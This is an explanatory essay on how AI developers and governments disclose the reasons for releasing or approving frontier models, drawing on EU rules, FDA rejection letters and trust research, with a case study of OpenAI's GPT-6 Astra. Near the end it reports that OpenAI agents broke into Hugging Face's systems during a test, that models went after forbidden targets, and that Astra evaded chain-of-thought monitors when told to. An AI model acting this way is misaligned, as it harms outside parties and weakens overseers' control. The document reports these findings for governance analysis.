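# Disclosing the reasons for AI model release and safety approval decisions

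## Release decisions, approval decisions and the reasons for them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and have to decide whether each new one is safe enough to release, to whom and with what safeguards. In 2026 the US government also began to suspend, delay and clear releases. Outsiders learn about the reasons for these decisions from what developers publish, government records they can request, and experts outside the company who examine a model or the argument for releasing it. Commercial confidentiality and security limit what outsiders can learn.

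Laws identify frontier models by capability or by the amount of computation used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act. The chairs who drafted it assumed that its duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years.

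### The forms a release takes

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access to a model, from fully closed to fully open, with staged, hosted, cloud and downloadable access in between. Four forms of access matter most for frontier models: use inside the company, access for selected partners, general access, and downloadable weights.

Developers are usually the first to use a new frontier model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Staff may run the model with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and may use it for the company's own AI research. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), this stage lasts weeks or months before a possible public release. The same paper also counts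 it as internal use when staff run an already released model with extra capabilities or weaker filters, so a company can have a less restricted version of a well-known product. Laws in California, New York and the EU now address the risks of internal use, but *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) found no standard procedure for reporting on them. Stix and colleagues also expect companies to keep some of their best systems internal permanently, which would make the decision to deploy those systems internally the only deployment decision.

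The next level is access for selected partners, such as vetted customers or the operators of critical infrastructure. The developer knows who they are and can give more partners access as it learns how they use the model. General access opens the model to anyone with an account, through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send the model requests). In both cases the model stays on servers that the developer controls. Researchers call this arrangement structured access. Its advantage, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it, is that the developer can enforce its usage rules, monitor what people do and revoke access.

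A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training, gives up control over who uses it and how. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, alter it and pass it on, and no one can recall the copies. The EU code therefore requires a developer to protect a model against theft only until it securely deletes the weights or posts them for download. Published weights alone don't make a model "fully open", a term that *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) reserves for models whose source code, training data and other components are public too.

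Each step needs its own decision because the argument for one does not carry over to the next. Suppose a developer considers a model safe because software monitors every conversation and flags suspicious ones to staff. That supports offering the model through an API but not publishing the weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the monitor. With internal use, the concerns are insiders who misuse the model and what the model itself might do with access to the company's research. Monitoring designed for outside users does little about either.

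### Who decides

A release decision is the developer's decision about whether to make a model available and, if so, to whom and with what safeguards. "The developer" can mean different people. In one arrangement that the EU code describes as acceptable, executives such as the head of research or of product are responsible for the risk, another executive who runs neither area monitors it, and a committee of the board oversees them all. Outsiders have some interest in knowing which of them approved the release, because a head of product usually has a launch date to meet.

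An approval decision is a government's decision to clear, delay, restrict or suspend a model, whatever the law calls it. In the United States the executive branch makes these decisions, on a rather loose legal basis. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, the government asks companies for a 30-day window to examine a new model before it goes to other trusted partners. The review is voluntary and is not a licensing requirement. Yet the same briefing mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. On 26 June, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI restricted a release at the administration's request, and Anthropic announced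 that the administration had approved a limited release of an Anthropic model.

Under the EU code, the developer itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, then reports to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models but has no regulation to enforce.

A single launch can involve both a release decision and an approval decision, and someone other than the organization announcing it may hold the reasons. When a company restricts a model because officials asked it to, it can truthfully give the request as its reason, but it may not know why the officials asked or may not be free to say.

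### The four parts of a statement of reasons

A statement of reasons is an account of why someone made a decision. It contains the standard they applied, the evidence they had, their reasoning from that evidence to the conclusion that the model met or failed the standard, and the decision-maker's identity.

The closest thing to a legal template is a measure in the EU code titled "Reasons for proceeding". It requires the developer to explain in detail why a model's risks are acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would no longer hold, and how it reached its decision, including whether outside evaluators influenced it. Other measures require the developer to set its criteria beforehand and assign responsibility to named offices. The code has no equivalent measure for decisions to hold a model back.

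Much of what companies publish about safety has only some of these parts. In an invented example, a developer has promised not to give the public access to any model that solves 20% or more of a set of difficult network-intrusion tasks without human help. Its new model, Heron, solves 14%.

| Kind of statement | What the developer might publish about Heron | What a reader still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
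| Test result | "Heron solved 14% of our intrusion tasks." | Whether 14% is alarming or trivial |
| Bare assurance | "Heron is safe for general release." | Anything beyond the conclusion |
| Description of procedure | "Our safety team tested Heron for three weeks, an outside firm repeated the tests and a committee reviewed the findings." | What the tests found, and what finding would have stopped the launch |
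| Statement of reasons | "We withhold general access from models that solve 20% or more of these tasks, because our specialists found that weaker models give a competent attacker no real help. Heron solved 28 of 200 with its safeguards off. Sampling error could put its true rate as high as 19.5%, which is still under the limit. Our chief risk officer approved general access on 3 March." | Whether the reasons are good ones |

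The third row is the easiest to mistake for the fourth because it is long and gives an impression of care. Details of procedure help a reader judge how far to trust the evidence, but a company could follow every step in that row and still release a model that had failed.

A score below a limit does not by itself show that the model is under the limit, but it can seem to, which makes the inference the easiest part to leave out. If the tasks are a random sample of the intrusion work that the developer worries about, a 95% confidence interval around Heron's 14% runs from about 10% to 19.5% with 200 tasks. If Heron had instead solved 7 of only 50 tasks, the score would still be 14%, but the interval would run from about 7% to 26%, and the developer could not rule out that Heron was over the limit.

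Heron's statement is complete, but it doesn't settle the matter because it allows only for sampling error. People who use a model often get more out of it than its testers did, by giving it better tools or instructions, and if they raised Heron's success rate by half, it would reach 21%. The EU code calls for a safety margin to cover this, as well as tests that draw out too little of a model's ability and safeguards that people get around. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers often leave such margins out. Readers who have the statement of reasons can spot the omission and object to it, which they couldn't do with only the test result or the assurance.

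The standard also needs a justification, including why it is 20% and not 10% or 40%. A pass rate on a test is not a probability of harm, so the justification has to connect the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests, only as an illustration, that a risk is unacceptable if the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is $10^{-7}$ (one in ten million) or higher. Getting from a score like Heron's to a probability like this would take a good deal of argument about who would attack what and how often they would succeed.

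Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers stop a release when a model crosses a threshold, while others require stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. If Heron had scored 25%, a developer in the second group could still have released it, but would then have had to show in its reasons that the safeguards work.

### Where the parts appear

Most of this material appears in three kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which thresholds matter and what follows when a model reaches one. The standard belongs in this document. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists such frameworks, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling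 Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

A developer publishes a system card with a particular model. The card reports the model's tests, safeguards and risk conclusions, and mainly provides evidence.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. A safety case is the closest of these documents to a full statement of reasons, because it starts from the assumption that the system is unsafe and must show otherwise. Buhl and colleagues add that it must also justify the framework by explaining why a model that stays under the thresholds poses no unacceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues doubt how well the method suits AI, because an argument about known hazards cannot rule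 out unknown ones. They also fear that a polished case would create a false sense of safety.

### Three audiences

The public, governments and outside reviewers can each use the reasons differently. The public includes customers, journalists, academics, rival developers and some people who would like to misuse the model. They can decide whether to rely on Heron, compare its 14% with the promised 20%, remember the promise when the next model is released, and press their representatives for rules. They cannot give the developer orders, and they can seldom check the 14% themselves.

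A government can ask developers for more information. Under the EU code, the AI Office may request additional random samples of inputs and outputs from a model's tests, and it can compare one developer's reasoning with another's. Some governments can also stop a release.

Outside reviewers, such as academics or specialist firms, can test the evidence itself. They might rerun Heron's tasks with better tools and find that it solves 22% of them. The EU code provides for independent evaluators to get access to a version of the model without its usual safeguards, where one exists. But the developer or the government still makes the decision.

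A developer can disclose its reasons to a regulator without disclosing them to the public. Under the EU code, the AI Office receives a full report on each model, with no passages removed unless national security law requires it. The full report includes reviewers' reports only as far as confidentiality obligations permit. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove anything from the summary that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must include high-level descriptions of the risk findings and the safeguards. It does not have to include the justification for going ahead or the account of who decided.

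The gap is clearer in the United States. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier testing agreements the government's standards institute made with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that the federal body that tests frontier models has stopped publishing its research. That body, long known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House finalised its framework for voluntary testing of frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

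## Does giving reasons make a decision more trustworthy?

People can misjudge whether a decision deserves their trust. In her 2002 Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that the aim should therefore be well-placed trust, meaning trust in people and institutions that are honest, competent and reliable. By that test, a developer that wins more trust by publishing its reasons has achieved something useful only if it deserves that trust.

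The argument for giving reasons has four steps:

1. People who know that they must state their reasons decide more carefully.
2. When they publish those reasons, others can find the errors.
3. Having given a reason in one case, they are committed to following it in later ones.
4. Their decisions are therefore better on average, and outsiders can tell the good ones from the bad, so trust can follow quality.

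These steps can fail separately. A developer might decide more carefully but publish too little for outsiders to tell. It might also publish a great deal that it wrote only after deciding.

Another argument for giving reasons doesn't depend on whether doing so improves decisions. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, in *Reasoned Administration* (2007), argued that giving people reasons treats them as capable of reasoning, whereas merely giving them orders treats them as objects to manage. He was writing about governments, which can coerce people. AI developers can't, but their releases may expose people to risks they never agreed to, which gives those people some claim to an explanation.

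### Care before the decision

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on whether people think harder when they have to justify themselves, and found that it depends on timing and audience. People became more self-critical if they learned, before making up their minds, that they would have to explain themselves to a well-informed audience that cared about accuracy and whose views they didn't know. If they learned this only after committing themselves, they mostly put their effort into defending what they had already decided. When they knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to shift towards it.

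A developer that drafts its reasons after setting a launch date is in much the same position as the people who learned too late, because its drafters already know the conclusion and their job is to find support for it.

In American courts, an agency has to defend a decision on the grounds it gave when it made the decision, so it has a motive to work them out beforehand. The Supreme Court set this rule in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let the managers of a utility company profit from shares they bought during its reorganisation, saying that court-made rules on managers' duties required this. The Court found that they didn't, and it refused to consider whether another ground might have justified the order. An agency can still reach the same result on new grounds, as the Commission then did, and the Court upheld that decision in 1947.

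A reason that an agency gives at the right time can also be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Commerce Secretary said that he was adding a citizenship question to the census because the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights. Internal government records showed that he had wanted the question from the start, and that his staff had then looked for a department to ask for it. The Court concluded that the stated reason was contrived, which it could hardly have known from the published explanation alone.

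The *Chenery* rule covers agencies, so no court applies it to a company's release decision. But a developer can get some of the same effect by committing to part of its reasoning in advance. In the invented example of Heron, the developer had promised its 20% limit beforehand, so nobody could accuse it of choosing the limit to fit the model's score. A reviewer with access to dated drafts and minutes could check much of the rest of the reasoning. Reasons that a developer writes after the decision may still be sound, and a reader can judge them on their merits, but they aren't evidence that anyone took care in making it.

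### Finding the errors

In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), readers could find an agency's error because the agency had to explain itself. The federal road-safety agency had scrapped a requirement that new cars have automatic seat belts or airbags. It explained that carmakers planned to comply mostly with detachable belts, and that it couldn't be confident enough people would leave them attached. The Supreme Court pointed out that this argument against detachable belts gave no reason not to require airbags, an option the agency hadn't discussed. The Court sent the decision back and said that an agency must show a rational connection between the facts it found and its choice. Heron's developer supplied such a connection when it explained why 28 tasks out of 200 put the model under its limit.

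The judges could see the gap in the agency's argument without any engineering data of their own. Missing evidence is much harder to notice. Suppose Heron's testers had also given the model better tools, watched it solve 15 of 50 tasks (30%), and left that result out. The published statement would be exactly the same, and a reader who checked every line would find nothing wrong.

Length is also a problem. O'Neill complained that openness often produces a mass of information that people can't assess, which does little to help them place their trust well. One reply is that most customers don't need to read a system card themselves if competent academics, journalists and rival companies go through it and report what they find. That works only if those readers have the time and the underlying data, and if they finish before the developer replaces the model. A clear statement of reasons helps them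 by identifying the results the decision rests on. If Heron's developer says it relied on the intrusion tasks, critics know to start there.

### What drug companies left out

Outsiders usually can't measure how much a company has left out, because they see only the company's account. Drug regulation is an exception. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug application in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. For years the FDA kept most of these letters confidential, at least until it approved the drug, and the public learned the reasons mainly from the company's press release. The European Medicines Agency, by contrast, has to publish its reasons for rejecting a product, according to Clinical Research News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015).

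In 2015 Peter Lurie and five FDA colleagues published a study in the *BMJ* that compared the two accounts. They took 61 letters from August 2008 to June 2013, split them into 687 separate statements, and looked for a matching statement in whatever the company had announced. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, quotes the main results:

| What the FDA's letters contained | Number | Matched in a press release |
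|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial for safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

These are percentages of what the FDA wrote. Gaffney's article at one point reverses the main figure, saying that only 14% of the companies' statements matched the letters. That would mean companies mostly announced things the FDA hadn't said, which the study didn't find. Managed Healthcare Executive (2015) reported that Lurie described the companies' statements as typically accurate but incomplete. In the study data that Pink Sheet (2015) published, 37 of the 61 letters had at least one match. The proportion did not clearly differ between drugs that the FDA later approved (17 of 25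 letters) and those still pending or withdrawn (20 of 36).

A later study found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. The FDA sometimes refuses to begin a full review because an application is too incomplete. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 refusal letters for applications submitted from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed that they had received 16 of the letters. Even counting partial mentions, they disclosed only 35 of the 644 reasons given in all the letters, or about 5%. No company released a full letter, although nothing prevented it.

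Companies with US-traded shares disclosed 14 of their 42 letters, and private companies disclosed 1 of their 35. The private company that disclosed a letter did so in a filing while preparing to sell shares to the public. Duties to investors seem to account for much of what companies disclosed, though the study wasn't designed to test that.

We can't use these figures to estimate how much AI developers omit, because a drug company's press release is a short announcement of bad news, while a system card is a long document about a model that the developer has decided to release. But omissions by AI developers would be similarly hard to see. A reader of the press releases would have found mostly accurate statements and no sign of what was missing. The researchers could find the omissions because the regulator had examined the same evidence and written its own account in letters, which they could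 read because they worked there. When an AI developer alone examines a model and decides to release it, there is no second account to compare with the developer's.

### The FDA publishes its letters

In July 2025 the FDA began to publish the letters themselves. It said that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, and cited the 2015 study's finding that they had left out 85% of its safety and efficacy concerns (289 of 341 statements). But the first batch of more than 200 letters added little. They concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved, and Wicks and Butler (2025) pointed out in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* that the vast majority were already public.

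The bigger change came in September, when the agency released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. It would remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information but keep company names. The FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, said the policy would help drug developers and investors and "above all" restore public trust, though the agency didn't say in the announcement how it would measure trust.

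The policy still had some visible effects. Capricor Therapeutics responded to the publication of its rejection letter by accusing the FDA of misinterpreting its data, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Publication had opened the regulator's reasoning to challenge as well as the company's, as supporters of giving reasons say it should. Investors' response was "unanimously positive", according to an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen quoted in BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA’s trove of rejection letters*. She thought the policy would place some limits on what less experienced management teams tell the market.

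Drug companies had more to lose. In April 2026 one of them petitioned the FDA anonymously, through a law firm, to stop publishing the letters. It argued that they revealed competitively sensitive information, including, in some cases, the fact that a company had applied at all. If the FDA insisted on publishing, the company wanted it to give companies notice and ten days to object, and to explain in writing why it had overruled them. The company also relied on the FDA's duty to give reasons, calling the new policy a departure from decades of practice "with no adequate explanation".

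There are serious legal doubts about publishing the FDA's refusal letters. Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, said that inaccurate press releases drove agency staff "crazy" but that publishing certain letters was "just not legal", according to BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. The FDA's own regulations treat the existence of an undisclosed application as confidential. The lawyer Eva Temkin made a similar legal argument, and RAPS's *Expert* also reported a concern that publication may hinder discussion between the agency and companies. Publishing the final letter but keeping the earlier talks confidential could address only part of that concern, because a refusal letter often starts the next round of talks.

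The FDA paused publication of its drug rejection letters in April 2026, then posted 14 more on 10 July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*. It has proposed a rule to strengthen the policy's legal basis. But Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the releases appeared to have stopped again by 12 November. The agency had announced prompt publication as its permanent practice fourteen months earlier.

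### Commitment to later cases

*Giving Reasons* (Frederick Schauer, 1995) explains that a stated reason has consequences beyond the decision it supports because it is normally more general than that decision. When Heron's developer justified its limit by saying that weaker models give attackers no real help, that reason applied to every model under 20%. Suppose its next model solves 24%. The developer can hold the model back, show that new safeguards make up the difference, or announce that the limit was wrong. If it releases the model without explanation, it invites questions about why the old reason no longer applies.

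Schauer regarded this commitment as a drawback as well as a benefit. Someone who gives a reason takes a position on cases they haven't seen yet, and may get them wrong. That helps explain why the law lets some decision-makers give no reasons. Juries don't explain their verdicts, and the US Supreme Court seldom says why it has declined to hear a case. An AI developer has a similar worry, because today's tests may be a poor guide to models two years from now. But in Schauer's account, a good enough reason can override the commitment, and a developer that changes its limit and explains why has still given outsiders something to assess.

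A developer can also give reasons too vague to commit it to anything. It can announce that it released a model "after weighing the full range of evidence", but that phrase would be equally true if it had decided not to release the model. O'Neill warned that openness encourages this kind of writing. For instance, employers who expect others to read their references may make them bland and uninformative.

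Readers can see when a reason is vague enough to fit any decision and treat it as a bare assurance, but they can't see what evidence is missing. Vagueness is harder to correct when each developer sets its own standard. Ziosi and colleagues contrast AI with aviation, where the regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents for all companies. They also found that AI developers tend to accept or reject risks one at a time and often leave out how the risks add up. A developer could therefore give a precise reason for accepting each risk without stating how much total risk it considers acceptable.

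### How people react to reasons

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust a decision more when they hear the reasons for it. Nearly all of these experiments concern public bodies, so they are only a rough guide to how people would respond to an AI developer.

People sometimes respond to a reason even when it explains nothing. For *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had someone ask 120 people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the request was for five copies, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said "because I have to make copies". When it was for twenty copies, 24% agreed whether they heard no reason or the empty one, and 42% agreed when they heard the real one. The experiment measured compliance with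 a small favour, which isn't the same as trust. Still, it suggests that people examine a reason more closely when they have more at stake, and most people who hear about a model release probably don't feel they have much at stake.

*When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues, 2014) tested different kinds of openness using short invented accounts of school decisions. People accepted a decision more readily if the decision-makers met behind closed doors and then carefully justified the result. Opening the meeting increased acceptance more than this only when the discussion came close to an ideal of fair deliberation. This supports publishing reasons over publishing everything. It is also slightly worrying because readers could not check whether the justification was the real one.

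Other studies show little benefit or a negative effect. De Fine Licht's earlier experiment on how health services set priorities, *Do We Really Want to Know?* (2011), found that transparency could make the decisions seem less legitimate. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen, Gregory Porumbescu and colleagues ran experiments in the Netherlands and South Korea for *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (2013) and found that the effect was weak and sometimes negative in both countries. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (2017), a review of 187 studies by Maria Cucciniello and colleagues, concluded that transparency had a better record of reducing corruption and improving financial management than of increasing trust.

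The experiment most relevant to safety decisions was about COVID-19 vaccines. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, 2021) surveyed more than 13,000 Americans and Danes, who read either vague reassurance about a vaccine or specific information that was favourable or unfavourable. Unfavourable information made people less willing to take the vaccine but more trusting of the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and didn't make people any more willing to take the vaccine. If the same holds for AI, a developer that is frank about a model's weaknesses may gain credibility but lose some customers, which would give its commercial staff a reason to prefer vagueness.

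Explanations may also matter more for trust than access to technical material. In *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023), Grimmelikhuijsen described two decisions made with the help of an algorithm, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision increased trust more than making the algorithm open to inspection, though the effects weren't consistent across the two cases.

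If a developer's reasons are bad, people who read them ought to trust the developer less, so a fall in trust isn't necessarily a failure. O'Neill's test is whether people trusted the right decisions, which an average rise or fall in trust can't show.

### How much publication should change a reader's mind

Probability theory gives a way to work out how far a careful reader should move. The figures here are invented. Suppose that 90% of releases are safe, by some agreed definition. Developers publish reasons for 95% of the safe releases and 80% of the unsafe ones. The second figure is high because a developer that releases an unsafe model usually believes that it is safe, or at least can write as if it did. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a release with published reasons is safe is

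$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.90}{0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.80 \times 0.10} = \frac{0.855}{0.935} \approx 0.91$$

Publishing reasons raises the reader's estimate that a release is safe only from 90% to about 91%, because safe and unsafe releases come with reasons almost equally often. A lack of reasons is more informative: out of 1,000 releases, 45 safe ones and 20 unsafe ones would have no published reasons, so a release without them has only a 69% chance of being safe.

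Now an outside reviewer examines the releases that do have published reasons. The reviewer endorses 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones:

| Out of 1,000 releases | Safe | Unsafe | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All releases | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Developer publishes reasons | 855 | 80 | 91% |
| Reviewer also endorses the release | about 770 | 24 | 97% |
| Reviewer declines to endorse it | about 86 | 56 | 60% |

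An endorsement raises the figure to about 97%, because the reviewer endorses safe releases three times as often as unsafe ones. A refusal lowers it to about 60%.

This calculation assumes that the review is independent of the developer's evidence. The 30% must apply to the 80 unsafe releases whose developers have already published reasons, and the evidence for many of those probably looks good. A reviewer who runs new tests might still catch most of them, but one who only reads the developer's results will tend to miss whatever the developer missed. If such a reviewer endorsed 85% of those unsafe releases, an endorsement would leave the reader about 92% confident, hardly more than publication alone would.

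The example also assumes that developers can choose whether to publish, and that readers consider only whether they did. If a law made every developer publish, readers would learn nothing from the fact that a document exists, and would again put the chance that a release is safe at 90% until they examined the contents. But the law might also make more releases safe. If having to write out their reasons led developers to find and fix 20 of the 100 unsafe models before launch, 92% of releases would be safe, which is a bigger improvement than voluntary publication gives as a signal.

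## What developers publish about their own release decisions

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for its ability to attack computer systems. Over the previous month it had published a warning that the rating was possible, an explanation of a pause in training, and an argument that the model's safeguards were now good enough for release. It published a long system card with the model. These documents come close to a full statement of reasons, but readers still have to trust OpenAI on several points.

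### How OpenAI rated Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. *Path to Astra* (2026), the OpenAI post that announced the rating, repeats the two conditions for Critical in cybersecurity, either of which is enough. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and write working "zero-day" exploits (attacks on flaws the software's makers don't know about) for many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

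Readers can check this wording against what OpenAI said in August, before it had settled on a rating. But the conditions contain no numbers, so OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a public test built from 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because the model may have seen the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different one and used it to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found two previously unknown flaws during testing.

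Ordinary customers couldn't repeat any of these tests on Astra, including the public one. OpenAI's charts show results with the access it gives vetted security workers, while the standard product refuses nearly all requests to write exploits.

OpenAI's experts then had Astra attack a browser and an operating system without hints. It broke the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the commercial version. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. It broke the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI didn't name either product because the flaws might still be unpatched. That is a sensible reason, but without the names, nobody outside OpenAI can judge how well protected the targets were.

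Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 tasks on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest tasks. OpenAI reported this shortly after its own finding that Astra could break hardened software, and didn't explain how it had weighed the two results. OpenAI and Irregular may mean different things by "hardened". OpenAI chose the stricter rating, so the missing explanation doesn't make the release look more dangerous, but it does leave OpenAI's published reasoning incomplete.

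The biology tests are easier to check. OpenAI uses four of them to decide whether a model reaches High, the level at which it could give a novice meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat. It compares the model's scores with those of human experts. Astra is trained to refuse dangerous questions, so it may score low by refusing questions it could answer. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts each refusal as a success.

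| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four thresholds with the adjustment and would have passed two without it. OpenAI treated the model as High, and a reader who disagrees with the adjustment can see how much it changed the result.

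OpenAI also concluded that Astra didn't reach the Critical level in biology, because it fell short on all four tests. It came closest when predicting which variants of a gene-carrying virus would assemble properly, where it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary and says they are difficult to set for the other three tests, where it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Those three tests use unpublished data, which keeps the answers out of the model's training but means readers can't see them.

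OpenAI introduced these tests in the same card in which it judged Astra, and retired two older ones. It also ran the old tests one last time and published the results, which avoided the suspicion that reporting only the new ones would have raised. Astra scored 0% on one old test, against a threshold of 30%, and 11% on the other, against a threshold of 90%, so the change of tests didn't affect the outcome.

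The card is less helpful on whether Astra could speed up AI research. In one test, the model had to find 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments. Astra solved 78%, which OpenAI describes as below its threshold for High. The text doesn't give the threshold, so readers can't check that conclusion.

### From the rating to the release

A model rated Critical can still be released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and for a Critical model it requires them during development as well. The decision to release Astra therefore depended mainly on whether its safeguards were good enough, and the standard for safeguards is vaguer than the standard for the rating.

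Some of the evidence is specific. When OpenAI tried to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, using prompts designed to defeat earlier models, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, up from 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran this test on the model alone, without the filters that surround the product. An attacker can of course try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of at least one success:

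$$1 - 0.915^{10} \approx 0.59$$

Real attempts aren't independent, and one success may not help an attacker much, but the figure still explains why OpenAI adds filters, account checks and human review. Four private firms attacked the model with these safeguards in place and found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

The other danger is that Astra might do harm without being asked. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI based a new test on that incident, with tempting targets that a model was not supposed to touch. Sol went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI also monitors Astra's actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works, and can pause a task that looks wrong.

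OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI included this finding among the seven points in its *Safety overview* (2026), the short summary it published on launch day. The company said that the evasion came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade, and that Astra broke safety rules less often than Sol.

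That reply relies more heavily on the tests of Astra's behaviour, because a monitor is most needed when those tests have missed something. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings. OpenAI published a finding that weakened its own case, which lets readers fairly question whether the two layers together are enough.

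### Who decided, and on what conditions

OpenAI's published account of the safeguards summarizes an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The internal report went to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group made a recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient.

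This tells readers that there was a procedure, but not what the group recommended, whether anyone disagreed or which leaders made the decision. The recommendation matters because the group advises and the leadership decides. The published account could read the same even if the group had asked for another month of testing. *Path to Astra* discloses even less. It says what "we believe" and names no decision-maker.

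OpenAI was clearer about the conditions. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Vetted defenders would get access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue, and accounts that looked risky would get a stricter version. In OpenAI's tests on writing demonstration exploits, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks under standard access and 92% under Daybreak Blue. The argument for releasing Astra therefore depends heavily on how well OpenAI checks who its users are.

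According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the safeguards might interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

### Anthropic's comparisons with earlier models

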